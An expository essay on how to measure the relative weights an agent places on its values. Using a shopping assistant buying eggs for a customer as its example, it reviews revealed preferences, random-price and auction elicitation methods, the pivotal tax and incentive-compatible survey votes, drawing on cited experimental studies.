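# Measuring how much an agent's values weigh when its choices do not show it

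## What it means to measure the weight of a value

Value learning is the task of inferring what a person or group values so that a machine can act on it. Daniel Dewey suggested the approach in 2011, according to LessWrong's wiki article *Value Learning*. He proposed giving a machine a pool of candidate goals, each with a probability, and updating the probabilities with evidence about people. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, argued that it is difficult if not impossible for programmers to write the goal down themselves instead, because a machine that pursues an incomplete goal may push whatever the goal leaves out to an extreme. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later framed the task as a game in which a human and a robot both earn the human's reward, and the robot starts out not knowing what that reward is.

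Two people can share every value and still disagree about what to do, because they weigh those values differently. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the task of teaching a machine what each value means in a given setting from that of teaching it how heavily a particular agent weighs each one. The weight of a value is how much a change in that value counts, in a common unit, compared with a change in another.

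Suppose a software assistant fills a weekly grocery order for a woman named Ana. It has learned that Ana likes to save money and dislikes cages for hens. These facts don't settle which eggs to buy when eggs from uncaged hens cost 2 euros more. That depends on the most extra Ana would pay to avoid caged eggs. If the assistant estimates 10 cents, it will buy caged eggs, and if it estimates 50 euros, it will pay almost anything for uncaged ones. If Ana says she never wants caged eggs, the assistant must also find out whether her limit is very high or she has a rule against buying them at any price.

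The assistant can't just use the average shopper's limit. Lusk (2018), in *Consumer Beliefs, Knowledge, and Willingness-to-Pay for Sustainability-Related Poultry Production Practices*, ran a simulated shopping experiment with over 2,000 American egg buyers. The mean premium for cage-free eggs was 1.16 dollars a dozen, but half the buyers would pay no more than 30 cents extra, and only a third valued the label at more than a dollar. An assistant that used the mean would overspend for about two thirds of its customers. Knowing Ana's demographics, beliefs and attitudes to food wouldn't help much either, because these explained only a small share of the differences between buyers.

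Ana's refusal has real counterparts too. Sakeni, Penn and colleagues (2025), in *Willingness to Accept to reduce animal welfare*, studied consumers in California, Massachusetts and Nevada, where state law bans the sale of caged eggs. They asked how much people would have to save on eggs before they would vote to lift the ban. Of 3,000 respondents, 32.5% would not do so for any saving, according to Faunalytics' *Are Consumers Willing To Give Up Animal Welfare Regulations?*, a summary of the study. The researchers then asked these people to guess how other residents of their state would answer. With the guesses included, the average required saving came to between 1.71 and 1.85 dollars, depending on the state; without them, it was between 1.33 and 1.57. So for a third of the sample, the higher figure rests on opinions about the neighbours. (In a thesis version of the work, Sakeni (2025), in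 *Willingness to Accept to Reduce Animal Welfare*, gives lower averages again, between 1.07 and 1.27 dollars a dozen.)

### Preferences, rankings and prices

A preference is someone's comparison of options, as when Ana prefers this carton to that one. A stated preference is what an agent says it prefers, and a revealed preference is what an observer infers from the agent's choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices, without referring to mental states, but most economists did not go that far. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. The distinction matters in practice for an assistant, because Ana presumably wants it to serve her normative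 preferences.

On its own, a preference gives only a ranking. Suppose Ana likes uncaged eggs best, caged eggs less, and no eggs least. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 fit that ranking, and so do scores of 300, 2 and 1. Both sets predict the same choice among the three, yet they differ enormously on how much the cage matters. (A machine that learns from rankings alone inherits this gap.)

We can recover the distances with gambles, a method that Frank Ramsey pioneered in the 1920s and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined in 1944. We offer Ana a choice between caged eggs for certain and a gamble that yields uncaged eggs with some probability and no eggs otherwise. We then adjust the probability until she doesn't care which she gets. If that happens at 90%, caged eggs are nine tenths of the way from no eggs to uncaged eggs on her scale of value, and the cage accounts for the remaining tenth.

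Another way is to use exchange. A trade-off rate is the amount of one good an agent would give up for one more unit of another. When the good given up is money, economists work with two quantities:

- Willingness to pay is the most an agent would give to obtain something. For Ana, it is the largest premium at which she would still take the uncaged eggs.
- Willingness to accept is the least an agent would take to give something up or permit a harm. For Ana, it is the smallest discount that would get her to switch to caged eggs. The survey about the ban measured this quantity.

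Ana may have reason to understate her limit. Suppose the assistant asks her for it, and the shop then charges her exactly that amount. If her limit is 4 euros and she suspects the shop would sell for less, she has good reason to say 2. A procedure is incentive-compatible when a truthful answer serves the agent at least as well as any other, and this one isn't. An ordinary price tag is incentive-compatible, because the uncaged eggs cost 2 euros more whatever Ana pretends, and she can only take them or leave them. A question with no consequences also meets the definition, but only trivially, since a lie serves the agent just as well as the truth.

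### The simplest model

Most of what follows needs only one line of algebra:

U = money + w1·v1 + w2·v2

Here U is how good an outcome is for Ana, and money is what she has left after shopping, in euros. Let v1 be 1 if the eggs come from uncaged hens and 0 if they don't, and let v2 work the same way for another value, such as a low-carbon farm. The assistant is trying to learn the weights w1 and w2. Multiplying every term by ten wouldn't change Ana's choices, so her choices can only determine the ratios between weights. The formula shows no weight for money because we set that weight to 1, so that w1 is in euros.

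Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a closely related model, a weighted sum with one component for each value. This model is convenient but requires strong assumptions.

Measuring the weight of a value assumes that it shares a common unit with other values. Philosophers call two things incommensurable when no single unit measures both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. More thought might settle the matter, or there might be no fact to find. Making the person choose wouldn't show that the question has an answer. *A short dialogue on comparability of values*, a forum post, points out that one can also make a person choose whether a mile is heavier than an hour. Ana's choice at least brings about an outcome she cares about, which makes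 her comparison meaningful for action but doesn't guarantee that she has a stable rate of exchange between her values.

It also assumes additivity, meaning that each value contributes the same amount regardless of the others. According to the encyclopedia entry, this requires strong assumptions about the independence of preferences. Ana's preferences could easily violate them. If she takes a low-carbon label as a sign of a decent farmer, the uncaged label may add less to a carton that already has the low-carbon label.

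Finally, a euro has to be worth the same to Ana in a good month and a bad one, whether 2 euros or 2,000 are at stake, and whether she is paying or receiving. Under that assumption, her willingness to pay equals her willingness to accept. Paying p for uncaged eggs leaves her no worse off as long as w1 − p is at least 0, so the most she would pay is w1. Taking a discount d to give them up leaves her no worse off as long as d is at least w1, so the least she would accept is also w1. In practice, experimenters often find that people demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Part of the reason may be that wealth limits what a person can pay but not what she can demand. Differences in wealth also make it harder to compare people. Lusk found that willingness to pay for cage-free eggs tends to rise with household income, so a richer shopper may name a higher price than a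 poorer one who cares just as much about hens.

v1 could also concern either Ana's own carton of eggs or a law that covers every hen in the country. Lusk measured the first and Sakeni and colleagues measured the second, so their dollar figures estimate different weights.

### A choice gives a bound

Suppose Ana buys the uncaged eggs at a premium of 2 euros. In the model, she has given up 2 and gained w1, so w1 is at least 2, but it could be 2.10 or 40. If she turns them down the next week at a premium of 3 euros, then w1 is at most 3, and the assistant knows that it lies between 2 and 3. In Dewey's terms, each purchase rules out the candidate goals that would have led Ana to do something else.

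Survey figures are also best read as bounds on how much people value something. In *Are They Buying It?*, a study of American consumers, almost 70% of respondents said they would pay at least 50 cents extra for a dozen eggs with a trustworthy welfare certificate, about 27% at least $1.50, and 2% at least $3.50. The most they would pay is therefore between 50 cents and $1.50 for roughly 43% of respondents, and between $1.50 and $3.50 for another 25%. For the 2% who would pay at least $3.50, the survey gives no maximum.

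Suppose the assistant offers Ana money to accept caged eggs, and she refuses every offer up to 100 euros. Either her weight is at least 100 euros, or no number describes it. She might have a lexicographic preference, which gives hens' welfare absolute priority, so that she considers price only when two cartons treat hens equally well. If the offers can rise without limit, no finite w1 captures that preference. The economist Gérard Debreu showed that no standard utility function represents the general version, with two goods in continuous amounts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* mention. But Ana would give the same answers to every offer up to 100 euros whether she had absolute priorities or a weight of 101 euros. If she refused higher offers too, that would raise her minimum possible weight but still not show which kind of preference she has.

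Even a plain bound depends on what else differs between the cartons. In Lusk's experiment, 64% of buyers would choose cage-free eggs over unlabelled ones at the same price. When the cage-free eggs were brown and the conventional ones were white, with "natural" and omega-3 labels, the share dropped to 41%. Correlated values cause a related problem. If every uncaged carton in Ana's shop is also low-carbon, the assistant can infer a lower bound on w1 + w2 from her purchases, but not how the sum divides. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues found this difficulty in simulations of drivers choosing routes, where correlations among the values made the weights harder to learn. *U.S. Consumers Value Farm Animal Welfare Above Environmental Sustainability* reports a survey designed to separate such values. In it, 1,200 Americans chose between eggs that varied in welfare, sustainability and price, and a majority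 took the higher-welfare eggs over the more sustainable ones. At equal prices, such a choice shows that w1 is larger than w2, but measuring how much larger requires a price difference.

People's choices also depend on their beliefs. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of a man who picks up a can of anchovies. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. Likewise, Ana may be paying her 2 euros because she thinks uncaged eggs taste better.

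An agent's choices can't show how it would make a trade it has never faced. De Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, for example, but has never had occasion to show this by running away from one. If Ana's shop has only ever stocked uncaged eggs, years of receipts are compatible with any w1, including zero. De Font-Reaulx thinks a machine can fill many such gaps by inferring values from other values. Someone who wants to avoid the flu and believes that a vaccine helps will value the vaccine, and its value depends on how much it lowers the risk. This seems right for things people want as means, but it helps less with Ana if she cares about hens for their own sake. In de Font-Reaulx's formula, the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus whatever it contributes to other outcomes. The intrinsic value is an input, so someone still has to measure it.

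### When words and choices disagree

When choices are missing, the obvious remedy is to ask the agent, but its answers are a second kind of evidence and may contradict the choices it has made. For example, Ana may tell the assistant that hens matter a great deal to her, while her receipts suggest otherwise. This can happen in at least three ways, which call for different responses.

Ana may be misreporting, perhaps because she wants to sound kind or is guessing about a purchase she has never had to make. Economists have traditionally dismissed self-reports for this sort of reason, since behaviour has consequences that talk usually lacks. Her receipts are probably the better guide here, but they are imperfect because, as Beshears and colleagues point out, people also act to send signals. Ana may buy the expensive carton because a friend is standing next to her.

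Or she may mean what she says and fail to act on it. Beshears and colleagues have evidence of this from retirement saving. At one company, two thirds of the employees surveyed said they were saving too little. A third of those planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did. At four other firms, between 25% and 43% of new employees had joined the savings plan after six months when they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% when the firm enrolled them automatically and let them leave. The paperwork probably did not change how much people cared about old age. Similarly, if the shopping app puts caged eggs in the basket by default and Ana never gets round to changing it, what she says is better evidence of her values than what she buys.

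Ana's value may also rule out the trade that would measure it. Psychologists call this a protected value, one that its holder says must not be traded for any gain. Ana might buy no eggs when only caged ones are on the shelf, turn down every discount on them, and decline to name a figure when asked. Her words and choices then don't show how strong her commitment is. It would be a mistake to treat her refusal to name a figure as a misreport or as a sign that the value has infinite weight.

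A single observation often fits more than one of these explanations, and this largely determines the order of work. The investigator first chooses a method of eliciting Ana's weight, then checks whether her answers respond to what they should, such as the price, and not to the default or the audience. Next, the investigator has to find the reason for each refusal before averaging it in with the prices. If a refusal hides how strongly Ana holds a value and no sale will reveal it, the investigator has to estimate that strength some other way. The assistant can use the results to shop only after these steps, and for some of Ana's values the result will be a range or a rule.

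## Naming a price: auctions, random prices and price lists

Ana has no reason to lie about whether she would buy at a posted price, but the assistant learns only whether her limit is above or below that price. If the assistant asks for her limit and the shop then charges that amount, she has reason to understate it. Economists avoid this problem by using her answer to determine whether she buys and something she can't influence to determine what she pays. In the examples below, her true limit is a premium of 3 euros for uncaged eggs.

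### The second-price auction

Suppose the shop has one carton of uncaged eggs left and several customers want it. Each customer secretly writes down a premium. The highest bidder gets the carton and pays the second-highest bid. In an example from *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on machine learning from human preferences, the bids are 2, 6, 4 and 1, and the person who bid 6 wins and pays 4. The economist William Vickrey published the theory in 1961, although stamp collectors had used such auctions since the 1890s.

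To see why Ana should bid 3, suppose the highest bid among the other customers is m. If she wins, she pays m and gains 3 − m, and if she loses, she gains nothing. So she wants to win only when m is below 3, and a bid of 3 does that. A bid of 4 changes the result only when m is between 3 and 4, and then she pays more than the eggs are worth to her. A bid of 2 changes the result only when m is between 2 and 3, and then she misses a carton she could have bought for less than it is worth to her. No other bid does better than 3, whatever the other customers do. If the winner paid her own bid instead, a bid of 3 could never gain Ana anything, and she would bid less.

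This proof assumes that losing is worth nothing to Ana. That is doubtful if she cares about hens, because the shop sells its last uncaged carton whoever wins. If hens are all she cares about, who wins makes no difference to her and her honest bid is zero. A bid measures the difference in value between winning and losing, which may be much smaller than the weight the assistant is trying to measure.

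### The random-price method

An auction needs rival bidders. In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak replaced them with a random price. In their method, Ana names her limit, and then a computer draws a price. If the price is at or below her limit, she buys the eggs at that price; otherwise she doesn't buy.

The proof is the same as before, with the drawn price in place of m. Ana's answer does not affect the price, so she should name the number that gets her every deal she wants and no others. The method also measures willingness to accept. Ana names the smallest discount for which she would switch to caged eggs. If the drawn discount is at least that large, she switches and receives the drawn discount.

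Ana must not know the price beforehand, and she has to believe that nobody will adjust it after hearing her answer. Goethe tried something similar in 1797. He left a minimum price for a poem in a sealed letter with his lawyer and asked a publisher for an offer. If the offer was higher than the minimum, the publisher would pay only the minimum. The lawyer told the publisher what was in the letter, so Goethe never found out how much the publisher was willing to pay.

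### What a wrong answer costs

Suppose the computer draws prices evenly from 0 to 5 euros and Ana says 4 when her limit is 3. Her mistake matters only if the price lands between 3 and 4, which happens one time in five. She then overpays by 50 cents on average, so the mistake lowers her average gain by 0.10 euros, from 0.90 with an honest answer to 0.80.

More generally, let R be the width of the price range and e the size of the error. If Ana overstates her limit, she may overpay by any amount x between 0 and e, and each such x has density 1/R. The expected loss is therefore

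(1/R) · ∫₀ᵉ x dx = e² / (2R)

An understatement of the same size costs the same, because she then misses deals that would have gained her between 0 and e. (The formula holds as long as both her true limit and her stated one are inside the range.)

Ana does best by naming her true value, but a small error costs her almost nothing because the loss grows with the square of the error. If she is off by 50 cents, she loses 2.5 cents on average. If the researcher carries out only one of ten decisions, her average loss falls to a quarter of a cent, which is hardly enough to make careful thought worthwhile. The economist Glenn Harrison raised this objection to auction experiments in 1989 (recounted in Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman, 2024, *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation*).

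A researcher could make errors more expensive by narrowing the range, but would already need to know Ana's limit roughly. Selling her twenty cartons at once would make the same error per carton cost twenty times as much, though she may not want that many.

The low cost of errors matters most when people don't yet know their own limits. Ana might have to read about farming for an hour before she could say what uncaged eggs are worth to her, and avoiding a loss of a few cents won't persuade her to do it. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) illustrates this problem with a formal counterexample, in which people start out without all the relevant facts and the best estimate of their average value is 0.5 whatever those facts turn out to be. Even so, the random-price method doesn't guarantee an average answer of 0.5.

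### The price list

In a price list, Ana sees a series of offers, such as uncaged eggs at a premium of 0.50, 1.50, 2.50, 3.50 and 4.50 euros, and says yes or no to each. A computer then draws one of the offers, and the shop acts on her answer.

If the computer draws the row for 2.50, Ana's answers on the other rows have no effect. So she can't do better than to treat each row as an ordinary price. She says yes up to 2.50 and no from 3.50, so the assistant learns only that her limit is between those two prices. But she never has to work out why she should name her true limit.

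The argument assumes that she considers each row separately. According to the review by Drichoutis and colleagues, Brown and Healy found in 2018 that showing all the rows together may undermine truthful answers, and that showing them on separate screens in random order may restore truthful answers. Freeman and Mayraz found in 2019 that people took more risks when a choice was part of a list than when they saw it alone, even if they knew in advance which choice would count.

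### When everyone gets the same outcome

Ana can buy uncaged eggs while her neighbour buys caged ones, but a ban on caged eggs applies to both of them. If the government asked people what the ban was worth to them and billed them that amount, they would understate its value and hope that others paid, but they would exaggerate it if they weren't billed.

The pivotal tax (or Clarke tax, after the economist Edward Clarke) remedies this. People pay only if their answer changes the group's decision, and they pay what the change costs everyone else. *Aggregation* presents the general version, which economists call the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism.

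Suppose three housemates share a grocery order and have to choose between supplier X, which sells uncaged eggs, and supplier Y, which has better vegetables. A values X at 30 euros and B values it at 20, while C values Y at 40. X wins by 50 to 40. Without A, Y would have won by 40 to 20, so A's presence costs the others 20 euros, and A pays 20. Without B, Y would have won by 40 to 30, so B pays 10. C changes nothing and pays nothing. The tax on each person i is:

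tax on i = (highest total value the others could get without i) − (total value the others get from the chosen option)

The first term doesn't depend on what A says, so A's payoff is A's own value for the chosen option, plus the others' stated values for it, minus a number A can't affect. A therefore wants the group to choose the option with the largest sum of A's true value and the others' stated values, and the group does so if A tells the truth. If A lies, any stated value above 20 leaves the result and the tax unchanged, while any value below 20 makes Y win, and A loses a net gain of 10. C could win by stating more than 50, but would then pay 50 for an option worth 40 to C.

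The tax has serious weaknesses, several of which *Aggregation* mentions. If A and B agree to state 50 each, X would win even if one of them dropped out, so neither pays anything. One person with two accounts can do the same alone. The 30 euros also have to leave the group, because if the housemates split the money, C could state 49 instead of 40, still lose, and collect a share of the higher taxes on A and B. Because the group adds up euros, a rich housemate can outweigh a poor one who cares just as much. In a national vote, one answer would almost never change the result, so a careless answer would probably cost even less than in the random-price method.

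### From two prices to a relative weight

Suppose the assistant finds that Ana would pay at most 3 euros for the uncaged label and 1.50 for the low-carbon label. In the simple model, w1 is 3 and w2 is 1.5, so the uncaged label counts twice as much as the low-carbon one.

Unlike the prices, the ratio doesn't depend on how much Ana values a euro. If she loses her job and each euro becomes twice as valuable to her, both limits should halve, but the ratio stays at 2. This also makes ratios easier to compare between a rich shopper and a poor one. It only works if the assistant measures both prices in the same circumstances and her budget limits neither. If Ana would pay 6 euros for the uncaged label if she could but has only 3 to spend, the ratio comes out too low.

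Diminishing value is another problem. Ana may care a lot about the first carton of uncaged eggs and much less about the tenth, while every low-carbon carton matters equally to her. A ratio measured on single cartons would then mislead an assistant that places a yearly order.

The value of one label may also depend on whether the carton has the other. Suppose Ana would pay an extra 3 euros for the uncaged label alone, 1.50 for the low-carbon label alone, and 3.50 for both. The uncaged label then adds only 2 euros to a low-carbon carton, and the low-carbon label adds only 50 cents to an uncaged one. The ratio of the two values is 2 if the assistant compares what each label adds to a plain carton, and 4 if it compares what each adds to a carton that has the other label. The assistant can detect this dependence by also asking for the price of the combination.

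### An auction of moral features

Bonnefon, Landier and colleagues (2025), in *The moral preferences of investors*, used the random-price method to measure how much people care about a company's effect on charity. Each participant started with 2 dollars, and a fund for a charity of their choice held another dollar. Participants then bid on shares in three companies that made profits of between 50 cents and a dollar. The first company had no effect on the charity fund. The second gave between 10 and 50 cents of its profit to the fund and paid out the rest. The third took between 10 and 50 cents from the fund and gave it to the shareholder. A wheel of fortune set the share price between 0 and 2 dollars, and participants bought the share if they had bid more than that price.

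To bid, people had to get a perfect score within three attempts on a quiz about where the money went. Of 1,047 recruits, 832 passed, and they made 2,496 bids.

In the main version, the charity gained or lost the money whether or not the participant bought the share, so someone who cared only about the charity's income would have no reason to bid more for a generous company. But bids rose by 37 cents for each dollar the company gave.

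Bids should have risen by a dollar for each dollar of dividend, since that money went to the participant, but they rose by only 61 cents. Bonnefon and colleagues attribute the shortfall to inattention and assume that people were equally inattentive to the charity's money. They therefore divide 0.37 by 0.61, which gives a relative weight that is also 0.61. On this estimate, when a company gives a dollar to charity, its owner values that as much as receiving 61 cents herself.

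Using a dollar of known value to correct the moral price is clever, but it assumes that participants were equally inattentive to the dividend and the donation. If they noticed a company's donation more than its dividend, 0.61 is too high. The dividend and the donation together explained only 8% of the variation in bids, so the estimate is much less informative about any particular participant than about the average one. That is a drawback for an assistant that has to shop for Ana.

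The researchers also ran a version in which the charity's money moved only if the participant bought the share. Bids then rose by 55 cents per charity dollar instead of 37, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13). The researchers conclude that participants cared about owning a good company, and they found no evidence that participants cared about their impact. But the standard errors are consistent with a difference of up to about 40 cents, so impact could still matter a good deal. Among participants with a college degree, the difference was slightly larger (55 cents against 33, p = 0.08). Multiplying all the stakes by five barely changed the results.

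Of the 718 participants who could also give to the charity directly at the end, only about a quarter did. So 0.61 is not the weight people put on the charity's income. An assistant that treated it that way might donate Ana's money when she only wanted to avoid owning shares in a company she disapproves of.

### How these methods fail

The easiest way to test whether people understand a procedure is to use it on something with a known value. Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, gave students a card that they could exchange for 2 dollars and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell it. Under the random-price method, the right answer is 2 dollars. Only about 17% of the students came within 5 cents of it, and the typical error was to ask for too much. Cason and Plott argue that some students thought they would receive the price they named, as in a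 first-price auction, and that economists can mistake such confusion for an unusual preference. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, broadly replicated the errors, but their further tests didn't support the first-price explanation. *Misperceiving Mechanisms* (2019), a set of lecture slides, lists similar failures in second-price auctions and pivotal mechanisms.

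Later results vary a lot. Burchardi, De Quidt and colleagues, in *Testing Willingness to Pay Elicitation Mechanisms in the Field*, found that 86% of participants in rural Uganda bid optimally for a voucher of known value. In an experiment at the University of Zurich, 98 of 139 students gave the right answers for a card worth 8.50 francs when they used a price list. Drichoutis and colleagues had much worse results online, with 2,575 people and cards worth 1 or 3 dollars. Only 31% of the answers in the random-price method were within 10% of the card's value, compared with 43% in a second-price auction with other participants. (The auction may have had an easier mix of cards, since people made their largest relative errors on the 1-dollar card and fewer of the auction rounds used it.)

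Real money made no detectable difference in the online experiment. The average error was 55% of the card's value when the payments were imaginary and 51% when they were certain. One would expect roughly this if accuracy earns people only a few cents. A researcher should therefore have people price a card of known value before asking about eggs, and put less trust in the answers of those who misprice it. The charity experiment's result of 61 cents per dollar of dividend shows that a quiz is not enough.

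**Price caps.** Horlick, Palma and Drichoutis (2026), in *BDM Design Elements Pre-Analysis Plan*, report that people's answers depend on the highest price the computer can draw, which in theory shouldn't matter. People asked for an average of 3.41 dollars for a 3-dollar card when prices went up to 6 dollars. They asked for about 74 cents less when prices stopped at 4 dollars, and for 5.45 dollars when the cap was higher than 6. Part of the difference may arise because people who answer more or less at random can go further above 3 dollars when the cap is higher. For their next experiment, Horlick and colleagues planned to require correct answers to 11 comprehension questions, but they note that people can get through such questions by trial and error.

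The cap can distort relative weights too. If Ana's limits are 3 and 1.50 and the range pulls both answers a fifth of the way towards 2.50, she will say 2.90 and 1.70, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.7. Researchers can check for this by giving different people different caps at random and seeing whether the answers change. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants used a slider from 0 to 10 dollars to price weekly subscriptions to personalised language models, and the average was 2.96. A figure like this is hard to interpret without such a check. The researchers also couldn't supply the subscriptions, and told participants so afterwards. If future participants come to expect this, they will no longer have a reason to answer carefully.

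**Shop prices.** Suppose Ana would pay a premium of up to 3 euros for uncaged eggs but knows that another shop charges a premium of only 2. Winning the eggs in an experiment would save her only 2 euros, so she should name 2. She might also name 2 just because the number is familiar. The assistant can ask what premium she thinks other shops charge. If it matches the premium she named, the assistant should treat that figure as a lower bound on her limit.

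**Paying and accepting.** In the simple model, Ana's willingness to pay equals her willingness to accept. The Zurich students also priced a box of chocolates, for which buyers would pay 4.78 francs on average and sellers wanted 8.62. Confusion can't fully explain the gap, because a strong gap remained among students who had priced the card correctly and worked out all their payoffs at the first attempt. Wealth can't explain much of it either, because a box of chocolates is inexpensive.

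It isn't clear whether willingness to accept or willingness to pay better measures someone's values, but the assistant should at least use the same one for every value it compares. If it used willingness to accept for hens and willingness to pay for the climate, a gap of this size would inflate the relative weight of hens by 80%. When the assistant is deciding whether to take away something Ana already has, her willingness to accept seems more relevant, and the gap between the two figures is a reasonable measure of the assistant's uncertainty.

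### Which method to use

For a single shopper such as Ana, a price list is probably the best choice. It requires the least explanation, and the Zurich students did fairly well with it. The assistant could spread the list over several weeks by drawing one real price for each order and letting Ana accept or refuse it. It would have to draw each price independently of her earlier answers, or she could refuse good offers to get better ones later.

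The random-price method suits a researcher who needs an exact figure from each person and has time for practice rounds with a card of known value. A second-price auction works when several people actually want the same item and each cares only about getting it. The pivotal tax is the natural choice for a shared decision in a small group, provided the members won't collude and can accept money leaving the group.

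All of these methods need a deal that somebody can carry out and that the person is willing to consider. They would not reveal Ana's limit if she named a high price out of duty or to look good. They would also fail if she refused to name a price, as some people did when Gregory Berns and colleagues ran an auction for their personal values. No researcher can sell Ana a nationwide ban on cages, so the assistant has to rely on questions about the ban.

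## Asking questions: surveys and when they reward a true answer

A survey can ask Ana what a nationwide ban on cages would be worth to her. In this method, called contingent valuation, economists describe something people can't buy, such as a ban or a cleaner river, and ask what they would pay for it. Some people decline to name a figure, which economists call a protest answer. For everyone else, the assistant needs a question whose answer lets it infer how much weight they give the good, and a reason to believe that answer.

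### Questions that give weights

Suppose the assistant asks Ana to rate from 1 to 7 how much various values guide her life, and she gives hens a 7 and saving money a 5. The assistant still can't tell whether to spend 2 euros more on eggs, because a trade-off rate needs an amount on both sides and neither rating refers to one. Baron (1997) writes in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* that most people will say life is more important than money, but they feel tricked if someone then asks whether they would spend 100,000 dollars to extend a random patient's life by an hour.

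Even when a question states the amounts, people often ignore them. In an experiment that Baron describes, people weighed holidays against salary in a job offer. When the gap between the best and worst holiday allowance doubled from 10 days to 20, they should have rated it roughly twice as important relative to a 10,000-dollar gap in salary, but they rated it no more important than before. People did better when they judged one gap as a fraction of the other, a technique called swing weighting. The assistant could ask Ana what fraction of a 100-euro saving would matter as much to her as a year's switch from caged to uncaged eggs. If she says half, the switch is worth about 50 euros a year to her.

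Questions about prices have the same problem. According to Baron, people in one survey would pay only 20% more for a car safety device that prevented 12 injuries per 100,000 people than for one that prevented 4. In another, people who named their own figure would pay 57% more to protect 57 wilderness areas than to protect one. Among people who said yes or no to a given price, the difference was only 34%. Baron thinks people judge how important the type of good is and turn that feeling into a number. If Ana does this, her price for protecting a thousand hens can't be scaled up to a million. The assistant should ask her about several quantities, and also name a sum of money and ask how many hens it would have to protect to be worth spending. If her answers conflict, it can show her the conflict and ask again.

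Many researchers now use choice experiments, in which people choose between options that differ in several features, including price. The analyst then looks for the weights that best explain the choices, usually with a formula such as

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = β1·(difference in feature 1) + β2·(difference in feature 2) + …

where P(A) is the probability that the person chooses option A. Suppose the best fit for Ana gives 1.5 for the uncaged label and −0.5 for each euro of price. A premium of 3 euros would exactly cancel the label, so w1 is 3. Because the researcher designs the options, they can include uncaged eggs from a high-carbon farm even if Ana's shop has never stocked any, which separates two values that her receipts can't.

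A fixed budget of points also forces a trade-off. If Ana has to divide 100 points between particular changes and gives 60 to a year of uncaged eggs and 30 to a year of low-carbon eggs, the implied ratio is 2. The researcher can get a price only if one of the options is a sum of money. But the result depends on how the researcher divides the list. Baron reports that when a researcher splits one item into two, such as by splitting the risk of disease into AIDS and other infections, people give the parts more total weight than they give the whole.

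### When a vote rewards the truth

All of these questions can imply a weight, but Ana may have no reason to answer them truthfully. Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, analysed how a rational person would answer a survey. Their central distinction is between consequential surveys, where the respondent cares about the outcome and thinks the answer might influence it, and inconsequential ones. If Ana thinks her answer changes nothing, economic theory does not predict what she will say.

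Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012), in *Truth in Consequentiality*, draw from that work four conditions that together make a survey question incentive-compatible:

- The respondent cares about the outcome.
- The authority can make people pay if the project goes ahead.
- The question is a single yes-or-no vote on a single project.
- More yes votes never make the project less likely, and at least sometimes make it more likely.

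The proof is short. Suppose the ban is worth v to Ana and would cost her household c in higher prices, and that a yes from her raises the chance of a ban by q. Voting yes instead of no then changes her expected gain by

q · (v − c)

Since q is never negative, she can't do better than to vote yes when v is above c and no when it is below, whatever other people do. As long as q isn't zero, its size doesn't change which answer is best, but a smaller q means she loses less by answering carelessly. If the ban is worth 20 euros more to her than it costs and her answer shifts the probability of the ban by one in ten thousand, a wrong answer costs her a fifth of a cent on average.

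These conditions are easy to break. If the survey asks whether Ana would donate to a campaign, she can say yes to get the campaign started and then keep her money. If a shop asks whether she would pay 2 euros more for uncaged eggs, a yes might persuade the shop to stock them without committing her to buy any. Catalog of Bias gives a medical example, in which people exaggerate how often they would visit a doctor in the hope that a new service will open near them. If the survey asks for the most she would pay for a ban, she has reason to exaggerate unless her bill depends on her answer.

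A series of votes gives respondents another opportunity to answer strategically. Ana might reject a ban that costs 60 euros, even though it is worth 80 to her, because the next page offers one for 30. Vossler and colleagues prove that a series can still be incentive-compatible if the government will carry out at most one policy, each question describes exactly one possible policy, and a vote on one policy doesn't affect the chances of the others. Respondents would have to believe that these conditions hold, and most surveys don't tell them how the government will use the answers.

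They also have to believe that the policy will work. *Shaded Truth under Consequential Risk* points out that people who trust the vote but doubt that the policy will be delivered will rationally state a lower value. For a risk-neutral person, the stated value is the full value multiplied by the perceived chance of delivery. If a working ban is worth 80 euros to Ana but she thinks there is only an even chance that inspectors will enforce it, she should reject any price above 40. This could also distort relative weights if she trusts the carbon inspectors more than the farm inspectors. The assistant could ask her how likely she thinks each policy is to work and divide her stated value for it by that probability.

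### A field test in Quebec

Vossler and colleagues tested the theory with 220 volunteers in Quebec City. Each person voted on 12 projects to plant rows of trees on farmland, at a personal cost of 10 to 75 Canadian dollars. In the clearest version, a die picked one project, and the chance that it went ahead equalled the share of people who had voted for it. If it went ahead, everyone paid their own listed cost, including those who had voted no. Two other versions also used real money but made the rule harder to follow or kept it secret until the end. In the last version, nobody paid, and the researchers said only that a government agency would see the results.

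The three versions with real money gave statistically indistinguishable values, so people apparently didn't need to understand the rule. For a mid-sized project, the average value was $45.05 in the clearest version and $59.63, or 32% more, when nobody had to pay.

The researchers also asked people how much they thought the authorities would take their choices into account. When they dropped everyone in the unpaid version who answered "weakly" or less, they no longer found a significant difference from the paid versions. This fits the theory, but only 30 people remained in the unpaid group, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. People also weren't assigned their beliefs at random, so those who expect the government to listen may differ from the rest in other ways, such as how carefully they answer surveys.

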